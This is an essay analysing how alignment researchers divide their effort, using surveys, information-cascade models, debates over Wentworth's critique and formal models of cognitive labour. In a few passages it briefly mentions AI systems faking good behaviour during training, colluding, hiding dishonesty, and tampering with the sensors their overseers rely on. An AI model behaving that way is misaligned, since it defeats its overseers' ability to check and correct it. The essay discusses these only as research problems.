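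Funders also support some theoretical work. Provably safe AI, which AE Studio's survey put in the theory group, had more announced funding than control. Much of the money for provably safe AI came from the British government, so a single enthusiastic funder can make an unpopular agenda relatively well funded.

### Where ratings and staffing disagree

The next table compares O'Brien and colleagues' ranking of 76 research areas with the closest entries in the 2025 Shallow review. The match is approximate because the two lists divide the field differently. The staff figures may include the same person twice where an area combines several entries.

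| Area | Place in ranking | Papers in 2025 | Estimated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for deception, scheming and situational awareness | 3 | 31 | 90–210 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 6 | 9 | 10–50 |
| Safety of interacting AI agents | 7, 8 and 11 | 24 | 20–25 |
| Control of untrusted models | 15 | 22 | 5–50 |
| Verifiably safe designs | 45 | 5 | 10–100 |
| Decision theory and embedded agency | 53 and 59 | 10 | No estimate |
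| Analysing features and circuits | 60 | 77 | 150–300 |

Tests for deception and scheming are favoured and well staffed. So are tests of dangerous capabilities in general, although tests of biological and chemical dangers have only an estimated 10 to 50 staff.

The safety of interacting agents is the clearest case of an area that is favoured but thinly staffed. Specialists ranked three of its topics in the top eleven, and Arb Research's estimate of its headcount is unusually narrow. Control and the detection of hidden capabilities may also be favoured but thinly staffed, but their ranges are too wide to tell. Control could have as few as five people or as many as fifty, which is about the size of the UK AI Security Institute's technical staff in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. Five seems too low, since control produced 22 papers.

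Decision theory and embedded agency, like most agendas in the theory group, are unpopular and have few people working on them. Verifiably safe designs are harder to classify because the specialists disagreed sharply about them, and the upper end of the estimate of how many people work on them is ten times the lower end.

The analysis of features and circuits ranked one place below embedded agency, which is surprising because sparse coding and reverse engineering, the two agendas where most of this work is done, have more papers than all nine theory agendas combined. This may be partly because O'Brien and colleagues asked about the effect of an extra $10 million. A specialist who admires the existing work could still think that another $10 million would add little to an area with so many researchers. But crowding can't fully explain the ranking, because embedded agency has hardly any researchers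 and scored about the same.

Some interpretability researchers seem to have reached a similar conclusion about their own area. The 2025 review has a separate entry for pragmatic interpretability, which applies simple tools to specific safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole network. An estimated 30 to 60 people already work on it, though the entry lists only three papers. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents ranked a similar area, checking and applying interpretability methods, 13th, so researchers may be moving towards work that respondents rated highly.

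### Why few people doesn't have to mean too little money

An agenda can be small because nobody has a good idea for the next project, so a low headcount doesn't show that funders should pay for more research. Many researchers think this is true of theory. We would expect a low headcount there if they were right, but also if they were wrong and had persuaded everyone else, so it can't be used to tell whether they are right.

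People may be scarcer than money, as attendees at the 2026 summit broadly agreed. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* calls the reduction of AI risk one of the world's most "talent-constrained challenges". MATS trains researchers, so it has an interest in saying this, but Coefficient Giving's behaviour also suggests a shortage of people. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes placements with the funder's technical team, lists talking to potential grantees "to pitch them on important neglected work". A funder that has to persuade people to take on a project evidently has money for it. In such an area, a good supervisor who could train three others would help more than a bigger grant budget.

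An area can also look small because of how its researchers are labeled. Someone who studies how AI agents exploit each other might work in a company's security team and be counted under safeguards, or not at all. Arb Research excludes much of cybersecurity, where much of the work on multi-agent security might take place. Before funding multi-agent security because the review lists only 20 to 25 people, a funder should ask the large companies how many of their staff already work on it.

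Grant applications are better evidence of a shortage of money than an index of neglectedness is. Two agendas might each have five people, twelve applications and three funded projects, so an index would rate them equally neglected. Suppose, though, that funders found only three good applications for the first agenda, but turned down five for the second that they considered just as good as the three they funded. Only the second agenda is short of money.

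## Do the answers show that researchers follow one another?

Interpretability and evaluations topped AE Studio's ratings, and together they account for half of the papers in the 2025 Shallow review. Researchers may have each weighed the options and reached the same conclusion, or they may have been herding, which means choosing a direction because others have chosen it rather than on their own assessment. If they were herding, 125 ratings might contain little more information than a handful. AE Studio's respondents also guessed what their colleagues thought, and those guesses make one explanation for the crowding unlikely but can't distinguish between the others.

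### Five explanations for a crowded field

The simplest explanation is that researchers agree only because they have seen the same good evidence. Interpretability researchers publish their results, other researchers read them, and most decide that the work is promising.

People can also copy each other without any wish to conform. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who face the same decision one after another and can see what earlier people chose. At some point it becomes rational for a person to ignore her own evidence and follow the others, since they presumably had reasons. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently modelled herd behaviour in the same way.

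Reputation is a more self-interested motive. In a 1990 model by Scharfstein and Stein, which Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise, a manager copies an earlier manager to look more able. A researcher might similarly expect people to doubt her judgement if her own odd idea fails, but not if she fails at interpretability alongside respected colleagues.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most members think. If most alignment researchers privately liked theory but believed their colleagues considered it a waste of time, they might all avoid it.

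Finally, funders and employers may pay for some kinds of work and not others, as when companies fund research that improves their products.

These explanations predict different survey results, although the differences are often hard to observe.

| Explanation | Do people's own ratings match their guesses about colleagues? | What else a survey might find |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Yes | Outsiders who see the results, but not the field's choices, rank the agendas the same way |
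| Information cascade | Yes | People's first impressions, before they saw what others chose, varied more than their ratings do now |
| Reputation | Not necessarily | People privately rate other agendas above the ones they work on |
| Pluralistic ignorance | No | People change their plans when they learn what colleagues really think |
| Incentives | Not necessarily | People would switch agendas if all of them paid equally well |

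AE Studio collected the answers needed for the middle column, but not most of those needed for the right-hand column. Its survey can therefore provide evidence against pluralistic ignorance, but we would expect matching answers from either shared evidence or a cascade.

### How a cascade works

Suppose two agendas, A and B, look equally good at the outset, but A is better. Researchers choose between them one at a time. Each has private evidence, such as a small experiment, that points to the better agenda 60% of the time. Each can see earlier researchers' choices but not their evidence. Anyone who thinks A and B are equally likely to be better tosses a coin.

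The first researcher has only her own evidence, so she chooses A with a probability of 60%. The second can infer the first one's evidence from her choice. If his own evidence agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. After two choices, the probabilities are:

- both chose A: 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 0.48
- both chose B: 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 0.28
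- they chose differently: 0.24

If the first two researchers chose differently, the third learns nothing from them and is in the same position as the first. But if both chose A, she should choose A even if her own evidence favours B. Her evidence cancels out the first researcher's, but the second researcher's choice still favours A, because he was more likely to choose A if his evidence favoured it. This leaves her slightly more confident in A than in B, at about 53%.

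The third researcher would have chosen A whatever her evidence, so her choice gives the fourth researcher no new information. He faces the same decision she did and also chooses A, as does everyone after him. This is called an information cascade. If the first two researchers both choose B, the worse agenda, everyone else follows them for the same reason.

Whenever two researchers choose differently, the process starts again, so the group eventually settles on A with a probability of 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.28), or about 63%. It settles on B about 37% of the time. For evidence that is right with probability *p*, the general formula is:

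chance of settling on the better agenda = *p*(*p* + 1) ÷ [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

A large group of researchers who follow one another's choices would do hardly better than one researcher working alone, who would be right 60% of the time. If 125 researchers instead shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be right about 99% of the time. Cascades also start quickly, and the chance that ten researchers choose without starting one is less than 0.1%.

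Now suppose somebody surveys the group after it has wrongly settled on B. Everyone would say that B is more likely to be the better agenda and correctly predict that the others would say so too. Yet about 60% of those who joined after the cascade began would have private evidence for A. Their answers would differ from the others' only in confidence. Those with evidence for B would be about 72% confident in B, and those with evidence for A about 53%. A five-point rating might show some of this difference, but a question about which agenda is best would not.

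In this model a little new evidence can also end a cascade. Suppose someone publishes one result that favours A and is as reliable as each researcher's private evidence. The next researcher would go back to following her own evidence, even if hundreds of people had already chosen B, because only the first few choices revealed anyone's private evidence.

A well-known researcher can start a cascade alone. If the first researcher's evidence is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, each of the others does best by copying her immediately. The group is then right 61% of the time, slightly less often than it would be without her. This fits the complaint in the written answers to AE Studio's survey that the field listens too much to a few thought leaders. But if the leader were right 80% of the time, the group would do better by following her than by starting a cascade among equals.

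In the model, people see only each other's choices, a situation that Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge is unusually uninformative. Alignment researchers also publish their results and argue about them at length. When people can see the evidence behind earlier choices, a long enough run of contrary results will change their minds. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, concludes that people who learn from others can pool information efficiently or stop learning altogether.

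Newcomers to alignment research can probably learn why other researchers made some of their choices, but in other cases they see only the choices. They can read hundreds of papers on interpretability, but few people write a paper about an agenda they gave up after three months, so a newcomer may see only that nobody works on it.

### What researchers guessed about each other

AE Studio found that respondents were much better at guessing how colleagues rated the agendas than at guessing their other opinions.

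| Subject | What respondents thought | What they expected the community to think |
|---|---|---|
| The four groups of agendas | Understanding existing models first, theory last | The same |
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | The community generally expects it |
| Alignment and capabilities work | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Significant alignment progress before AGI | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Less hopeful |
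| Whether the field should be more multidisciplinary | More than 55% agreed | A lukewarm response |

The first row is evidence against pluralistic ignorance about the broad groups. Theory came last in both the ratings and the guesses. If most researchers secretly preferred theory and thought they were alone, it would have done badly only in the guesses.

The guesses don't prove AE Studio's further conclusion that researchers have a well-calibrated picture of their field. Suppose that 70 out of 100 researchers prefer evaluations and 30 prefer theory, and each assumes that everyone else agrees with them. Then 70 will guess that the community prefers evaluations and 30 that it prefers theory, which matches the real opinions perfectly even though nobody knows anyone else's view. Psychologists call this tendency to assume agreement the false consensus effect. To rule it out, someone would have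 to check whether respondents who liked theory still expected the community to put it last. This should be possible because the anonymised answers are public.

AE Studio designed the paired questions to look for effects like false consensus. But in its most striking results, the majority underestimated how many colleagues shared its views on AGI and capabilities, which is closer to the opposite.

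The agreement on the ranking also covers only four very broad groups. The specialists O'Brien and colleagues surveyed rated the popular analysis of features and circuits low, and each may have assumed that few colleagues shared their doubts. Nobody asked them what they thought their colleagues believed, so pluralistic ignorance about particular agendas is still possible.

Respondents generally expected their colleagues to see AGI as closer, progress as less likely and capabilities research as more in conflict with alignment than the sample did. One possible reason is that the people who write most about these subjects are more worried than the average researcher.

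Such mistakes could indirectly affect which agenda a researcher chooses. Someone who thinks that funders and colleagues expect AGI within five years might drop a ten-year theoretical project, even if she herself expects AGI later. Someone else might avoid research on brain-like AGI because he thinks colleagues would object that it could help build more capable systems. This is speculation, since AE Studio didn't ask whether respondents had avoided an agenda because of what others might think.

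The capabilities result is also less certain than the others. Two respondents complained that the questions were unclear. AE Studio interpreted the result to mean that researchers thought capabilities were advancing so quickly that alignment work could hardly speed them up, but it wanted a more precise follow-up to find out what respondents meant.

### The contrast with effective altruists

In its parallel survey of people active in effective altruism, AE Studio found that respondents preferred causes such as global health and animal welfare, but guessed that others in the movement would prefer AI risk and existential risk in general. On a five-point scale, the average guess was 4.43, while the actual rating was 3.84.

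Respondents' guesses about each other's priorities resembled the movement's spending more closely than their own ratings did. AE Studio suggests that major funders such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) care more about existential risk than most people in the movement do. If so, respondents may have mistaken the funders' priorities for each other's. They made a similar error about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. About 25% of respondents agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, but respondents predicted that more than 40% would.

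The alignment sample's ranking of agendas showed no such gap, but funders could still have influenced it. If they mostly fund people who already like evaluations, those people will stay in the field, rate evaluations highly and correctly guess that their colleagues do the same. Evidence of influence would be in the opinions of people who had left the field or never got in, and the survey didn't reach them.

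The contrast may also be weaker than it looks, because the most engaged members in the larger survey of the movement ranked AI risk and biosecurity first. AE Studio's respondents were highly engaged too, since AE Studio had sought people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. It found no significant difference between respondents with more and less experience in the movement in how promising they thought work on AI risk was.

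If the larger survey is closer to the truth, AE Studio's respondents guessed the movement's priorities correctly and appeared to misunderstand them only because the sample was unusual.

The same could be true of some of the alignment results. Suppose that 40% of the sample expected AGI within five years, and 60% of the whole field did. A respondent who guessed that most of the field expected it would be right, but AE Studio would count the guess as a mistake. Most of the alignment sample was fairly new to the field, so its views may well have differed from those of more senior researchers. The ranking of agendas is less likely to have this problem, because applicants and mentors at MATS had similar preferences.

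### Do researchers choose what is easy?

Researchers can also crowd into the same problems without following one another. In December 2024, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks they work on problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not solving them would help humanity survive. He tries to explain how the field got into this position, and refers readers to other posts for the argument that current research is unhelpful.

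His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers: Alice, who works on eliciting latent knowledge, and Bob, who works on debate between AI systems. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress, and moves to governance. Bob has produced some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him, even though it is hard to measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

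If this happened many times, the field would fill with people like Bob. Suppose 100 newcomers start on eliciting latent knowledge and 100 on debate, and a year later 10 of the first group and 60 of the second remain. Of those 70, 86% would be working on debate, even though the newcomers had split evenly. They would probably also sincerely rate debate highly in a survey. A survey of current researchers can't correct for this, because it leaves out people like Alice, who have left the field.

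Selection of this kind rewards visible progress, but the research it favors isn't necessarily bad. Wentworth concedes that under this model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Someone who works on debate because it is making progress may have chosen well.

He thinks companies select ideas in a similar way. An executive who wants to build AGI first will prefer a safety expert whose theory seems to permit it over one who says that alignment is very hard and that nobody should be racing.

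Wentworth's other explanation is psychological. A third newcomer, Carol, notices a deep problem with eliciting latent knowledge: a capable system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so they might never find out that something had gone wrong. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, has no idea where to start, and goes back to something easier. She may then justify the easier work, perhaps by saying that it will help with near-term systems and that those systems can solve the rest. Most often, he says, she just doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful. This part of his argument comes closest to herding, since Carol relies on other people's approval instead of judging the work herself.

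He also blames recruitment. Many people enter the field through effective altruist student groups, and he thinks most of them lack the technical background to see how to start on the hardest problems. He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing one. Its members would be less likely to copy the existing field, although they could still copy each other.

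### An earlier version of the complaint

Nate Soares of MIRI had made a related complaint in 2022. He was worried that an AI system might suddenly become capable in many new areas while the good behaviour its developers had trained into it failed to carry over, a problem he calls the sharp left turn. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but once people became intelligent enough, they invented birth control.

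He then asked whether each of the other researchers' plans would solve this problem if it succeeded. He counted about three approaches, supported by MIRI, that addressed part of it, and one or two others that might help if they did far better than he expected. At least nine either assumed the problem would not arise or tried to avoid it. Training AI systems to be truthful, for example, would help only if truthfulness survived the sudden gain in ability, and he saw no reason why it should survive better than any other goal.

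Soares thought the field was neglecting a problem of normal difficulty, and predicted "death by problem not assailed". Like Wentworth, he was giving his own judgement of which problems matter. Someone who expects AI systems to improve gradually would arrive at a very different count, because they would see more value in methods that work on current models. Soares also wanted people to put more effort into interpretability, although he thought researchers were aiming too low.

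A researcher who had worked on the truthfulness proposal agreed with Soares on one point, that the proposal had never been an attempt to solve the hard part of alignment. He hoped it would help society handle difficult problems and attract talented people who would not otherwise work on alignment. He did not attack the hard part directly because he could not see it clearly and feared that anything he tried too early would miss the point. He preferred to make progress where he could and return to the central problem from time to time. He also wanted more people to spend a little time trying to understand that problem, even if they then went back to other work.

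His answer describes a deliberate choice to work on what is tractable. But Wentworth says that people who avoid hard problems will always find a justification, and one of those he lists is very similar to this answer. If he treats every researcher's explanation as a rationalisation, no survey answer could count against Wentworth's theory. It would need evidence from what people do, for example that newcomers with stronger technical backgrounds more often choose the hard problems and make progress on them.

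Specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues rated eliciting latent knowledge as important, but thought it hard to advance with the available funding. Their answers give some reason to doubt that researchers have simply stopped thinking about the hard problems.

### Replies to Wentworth

In a later review of *The Field of AI Alignment*, one reader objected that much of what Wentworth criticises is correct prioritisation, because choosing tractable problems is usually sensible. A problem could be ten times as important as another and still be a poor choice if effort on it achieved a hundredth as much. The reviewer also thought that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people at MATS, and that the post mostly expressed a physicist's taste in research. Another reviewer found the post's account of recruitment and flinching insightful, but thought people could do great alignment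 work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

The researcher Leo Gao compared alignment with the history of AI. Many language researchers used to dismiss neural networks as shallow pattern matching unrelated to real understanding. Most papers on neural networks were unimportant, but a few led to very capable systems. He argued that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like a direct attack on it, and that a field can make rapid progress even if most of its work is useless.

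Wentworth replied that the problem in alignment was that the bad work was the most popular, not that there was so much of it. Gao answered that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too, since many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed an important early paper on how performance improves with scale. Gao's point weakens the claim that popular but unhelpful research will doom the field, because a few unpopular projects may be enough for it to succeed. It also makes high ratings from colleagues weak evidence that an agenda will work.

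In this exchange, Wentworth made a large exception for interpretability. He thought most of the work was poor, but that the social pressures there were not too bad. He said interpretability would plausibly be on track to deal with the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have. His criticism therefore applies less than its general tone suggests to interpretability, one of the two favourites in AE Studio's survey.

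Other commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* questioned whether theorists can tell when they are making progress. Experiments at least show researchers when an idea fails, but a theorist can spend years on elegant mathematics that never becomes useful. Her proofs could mislead her just as Bob's tangible results may mislead him. Another commenter thought Alice had given up too early. The known objections to debate and to eliciting latent knowledge concern the worst case, and don't prove that a combination of imperfect methods would fail.

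One reply described something very like a cascade. Its author, whom MIRI had once supported, thought MIRI's theoretical work was important to any serious approach to alignment. But when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. The author thought this unjustified, and blamed MIRI's failure partly on poor organisation and neglect of earlier research. If that is right, researchers abandoned theory because one well-known group had given up, even though its failure was partly due to causes that had little to do with theory. They may also have had better reasons, since MIRI published much of its thinking and some people probably read it and found the approach unconvincing.

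One commenter thought the incentives created by Open Philanthropy and Anthropic were about as important as anything in Wentworth's account. A doctoral student in physics, the sort of person Wentworth wants to recruit, wrote that the only obvious way into the field was to apply to MATS, and expected this to lead to exactly the kind of research he had criticised. Such a newcomer might join a popular agenda because it has supervisors, without being persuaded by it or caring what colleagues think.

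### Which explanations remain open

Of the five explanations, AE Studio's survey makes only pluralistic ignorance unlikely, and only for the four broad groups of agendas. Researchers put theory last and knew that their colleagues did too.

The ratings also count against a simple version of the reputation and incentive explanations, in which people work on evaluations for their careers but privately think theory is more promising. If that were true, many of them could have said so in the survey without harming their careers, and they would have rated theory higher. The analysis of features and circuits fits this version better, though its low rating may partly reflect how crowded it already is.

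Money and status could still affect the answers in subtler ways. People may come to believe in the work they are paid to do, and funders may select people who already believe in it. Either would produce sincere ratings that match the field's spending. The selection by visible progress that Wentworth describes would do the same, whether or not that progress was useful.

It is even harder to tell shared evidence from a cascade, because researchers could give AE Studio identical answers whether they had all studied the evidence carefully or had copied the first few. A cascade across the whole field seems unlikely, since researchers publish so much of their evidence. The specialists' sharp disagreements about verifiably safe designs and about features and circuits also suggest that many of them formed their own opinions. The most plausible cascade is away from theory, because people can see that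 others have left it more easily than they can find out why. The 125 ratings should therefore count as fewer than 125 independent judgements, but the surveys don't show how many fewer.

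## If researchers agree on the best agenda, should most of them work on it?

Most alignment researchers shouldn't necessarily work on the best agenda, even if they all judged the agendas carefully and independently and ranked them correctly. How many people should work on each agenda also depends on how much each extra person adds and whether the agendas would fail for the same reasons. If extra people add little and the agendas would fail for different reasons, a sizeable minority should work on the second choice. Concentrating people on the best agenda makes more sense if agendas need large teams, if time is short, or if the alternatives would fail along with the favourite.

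### Why a ranking isn't an allocation

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray images or build models by guesswork, and they all agree that any one chemist has a better chance with X-rays. So they all use X-rays, and they never find the answer, because only model building could have revealed it. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better if some of them had built models despite the worse odds.

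The same can happen with research agendas. Suppose that a field has 100 researchers and two agendas, A and B. There is a 50% chance that A can work at all and a 30% chance that B can. If an agenda can work, *n* people find a workable solution with this probability:

1 − e^(−*n*/20)

That comes to 39% for 10 people, 63% for 20, 95% for 60 and 99% for 100, so each extra person adds less than the one before. All these numbers are invented, and one workable solution is enough.

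If all 100 people work on A, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.50. Moving 40 of them to B lowers A's chance slightly, to 0.475, and gives B a chance of 0.26. The overall chance of success depends on how the two agendas' prospects are related.

| When B can work | All 100 on A | 60 on A, 40 on B |
|---|---|---|
| Only where A can't | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Independently of A | 0.50 | 0.61 |
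| Only where A can | 0.50 | 0.49 |

In the independent case, the field fails only if both groups fail, so the chance of success is 1 − (1 − 0.475)(1 − 0.26), or 0.61. In the last row, there is a 20% chance that only A can work and a 30% chance that both can, so the chance of success is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.99, or 0.49. The last row might describe a case where A is a way of breaking a neural network down into understandable parts and B is a lie detector built from those parts. Researchers on B would achieve nothing unless A could work, and if A could work, the researchers on A would probably succeed without them.

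Splitting the field gains 11 percentage points if the agendas are independent and loses less than one point if B depends entirely on A. A funder who is unsure which is true should therefore split the field unless she is more than about 93% sure that B depends entirely on A.

The relation between agendas can matter more than their ranking, because a poor agenda that succeeds or fails independently of the favourite can be a better addition than an excellent one that duplicates it. Suppose B had a 50% chance, the same as A, but could work only in exactly the same circumstances as A. The chance of success would be 0.50 however the field divided its people. If B had only a 10% chance but was independent of A, the 60/40 split would give 0.52.

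The exact split matters much less. With the original numbers and independent agendas, the best split is 58 to 42, but moving only ten people to B achieves about half of the possible gain, raising the chance of success to 0.55.

Some agendas complement each other. A test for deception and a training method that prevents it may both be necessary. If success required both A and B, the best division in this example would be 50/50, even though everyone ranks A higher, because neither is useful without the other.

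### Would alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far different alignment techniques share failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Developers increasingly rely on several imperfect safeguards at once, a strategy known as defence in depth. With ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

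Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. If a single condition defeats all ten safeguards 1% of the time, the risk of total failure is at least 1%, a hundred million times what it would be if the safeguards failed independently.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques:

- training on human ratings of a model's answers (RLHF)
- training on an AI system's ratings, guided by written principles (RLAIF)
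- weak-to-strong generalisation
- debate
- representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals to pursue in the world
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then trains the systems on the combined results

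They checked each against seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
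| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven conditions because they all use feedback to adjust a conventionally trained model. The 2025 Shallow review puts weak-to-strong generalisation in a different group from most training methods. A funder who moved money between those groups to diversify would still be exposed to most of the same failures.

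Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Debate might expose a model that is faking good behaviour, a problem that could defeat representation engineering, while representation engineering doesn't depend on people's ability to judge difficult answers. Of the seven conditions, only dangerous generalisation threatens both. Dung and Mai therefore want much more research on whether developers can combine them. They also argue that the field should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others, as the example of the independent 10% agenda suggests.

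Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. Their table records whether a technique could fail under a condition, but not how likely that is. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to collusion and still fail on different occasions. The table also marks iterated amplification as safe from faked good behaviour and collusion, although their text describes it as prone to both. The analysis leaves out evaluations and the monitoring of deployed systems, which both did very well in the surveys. Dung and Mai consider these promising additions because they work so differently from the seven techniques, but nobody has yet checked them in the same way.

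### Will researchers spread out on their own?

Some researchers have to choose the agenda with worse odds, and Kitcher thought that ambition might persuade them to. Suppose that whoever finds the solution wins a prize, and that everyone working on the successful agenda has an equal chance of being that person. With all 100 people on A, each has about a 0.5% chance of the prize. The first to move to B would have about a 1.5% chance, so she moves, and others follow until nobody can gain by switching. With the numbers above, and Kitcher's simplifying assumption that A and B can't both succeed, 66 people end up on A and 34 on B. A group of researchers who care only about the prize therefore has a 0.73 chance of success, which is only slightly below the best possible 0.74 and much higher than the high-minded chemists' chance.

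Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) makes a similar case for the way science gives credit. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, at the expense of everyone else who was close to making it. Strevens argues that this helps distribute people and resources among research programmes in a way that benefits society. His *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines how the rule might fail to do so.

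Alignment research may not meet the conditions for this to work. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. But a training method might appear to make a model honest when it has only taught the model to hide its dishonesty. The prize would then go to a false solution, and people might stop looking for a real one. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that Kitcher's and Strevens's favourable view of the priority rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that the rule systematically discourages people from checking. Most alignment researchers also depend on salaries and grants, which they can lose long before anyone awards a prize. If employers and funders prefer A, moving to B may be a bad career decision even for someone more likely to make a breakthrough there.

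### Can simulations show how many people should explore?

In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated scientists exploring a grid of 10,201 possible research approaches. Most squares are worthless, but two hills contain valuable approaches, with the best at the top. "Followers" prefer squares that others have already visited, and "mavericks" prefer new ones. A group of 400 followers explored only 17% of the valuable squares, while 400 mavericks explored 90% in much less time. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised the share explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks help followers escape when they are stuck. Because being a maverick probably takes more resources, they thought the ideal community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

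Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found a mistake in the simulation's code. Followers moved to visited squares that were as good as their own, when they should have moved only to better ones, so a follower on worthless ground would step back and forth between two squares forever. After the researchers corrected this, mavericks no longer helped the followers. A group of 100 followers explored 23% of the valuable squares by themselves, and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mixed groups did better only because the mavericks were good explorers.

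Other models do find that a mixture helps under certain conditions. In Thoma's (2014) model, from *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, having both explorers and people who develop existing work helps, provided that scientists can change topics fairly easily and know about research unlike their own. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that diversity helps only if the problems are hard enough. Alignment is probably hard enough, but it is less clear that an interpretability researcher could easily switch to agent foundations. Alexander and colleagues also warn that the benefits depend on features of the landscape that scientists may have no way of knowing.

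The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled a different danger, that a community may settle on an answer too early. In his models, scientists repeatedly choose between two options, such as an old drug and a new one, and learn only from their own and their contacts' results. If everyone sees the same unlucky results for the better drug, they may all abandon it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would change their minds. Zollman found that groups whose members had fewer contacts took longer to agree but were more often right.

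This happened in medicine. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in the human stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. Researchers didn't take the idea seriously again for about thirty years, and it turned out to be correct.

In Zollman's simulations, the benefit of limited communication depended on the two options being almost equally good, so it doesn't show that alignment researchers should talk to each other less. He had set the success rates at 50% and 50.1%. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a higher rate for the better option. At 51%, groups with few contacts were right only about two percentage points more often than fully connected ones, and at 53% the advantage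 vanished. Rosenstock and colleagues also found that, more generally, communities do better if they keep testing several options for a while before they agree. But Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, point out that whatever keeps a community diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

These models support keeping some people on unpopular agendas, but they can't show whether that should be 5% of the field or 40%.

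### When concentration is better

The two-agenda example favours splitting partly because the first few people on an agenda achieve the most. But in many projects, a group may need engineers, computing power and shared tools before it can produce anything useful. Kitcher also considered agendas that progress slowly until they have a critical mass of people. Suppose A and B each need 100 people to reach their full potential. On his curve, 10 people would achieve 3% of it, 40 people 35% and 60 people 65%. Putting everyone on A still gives a 0.50 chance of success, but the 60/40 split now gives only 0.40, even if the agendas are independent.

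The need for a critical mass also stops people from spreading out voluntarily, because the first person to leave A achieves almost nothing alone. Kitcher's remedy is for several people to move together, for example when the head of a laboratory changes direction and takes the graduate students along. A funder could do the same for an unpopular alignment agenda by hiring a whole team at once, whereas ten separate grants to people working alone might achieve very little.

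Short timelines have a similar effect. If the 100 researchers in the original example had only a fifth of the time, they might achieve only what 20 could have before. Putting all of them on A would then give a 0.32 chance of success, compared with 0.30 for the 60/40 split if the agendas are independent. Sixty people would no longer be enough to achieve most of what A can, so moving the other 40 off A would reduce its chance of success by more than before.

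Kitcher reaches much the same conclusion about rival theories. Suppose that exactly one of two theories is true, with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, and that there are enough people to give both a fair trial. On his assumptions, dividing the work is better if:

*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁

Here *p* is the chance that supporters of the true theory can overcome its current problems, *u*₂ is the value of settling the question after working on both theories, and *u*₁ is the value of everyone developing the true theory from the start. If the theories are almost equally likely, the right-hand side is close to zero and the community should usually divide between them. But if AGI will arrive soon, a late answer may be worth very little. Then *u*₂ is small, and it may be better for everyone to work on the more likely theory.

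A shortage of supervisors is mostly a reason to expand B slowly, rather than to put everyone on A. Suppose 40 newcomers join B, but it has only one experienced supervisor, so they achieve no more than ten people normally would. In the original example, with independent agendas, the chance of success falls from 0.61 to 0.54. That is still better than putting everyone on A, which may be short of supervisors too. Sending only ten people to B and keeping the other 30 on A would be better still.

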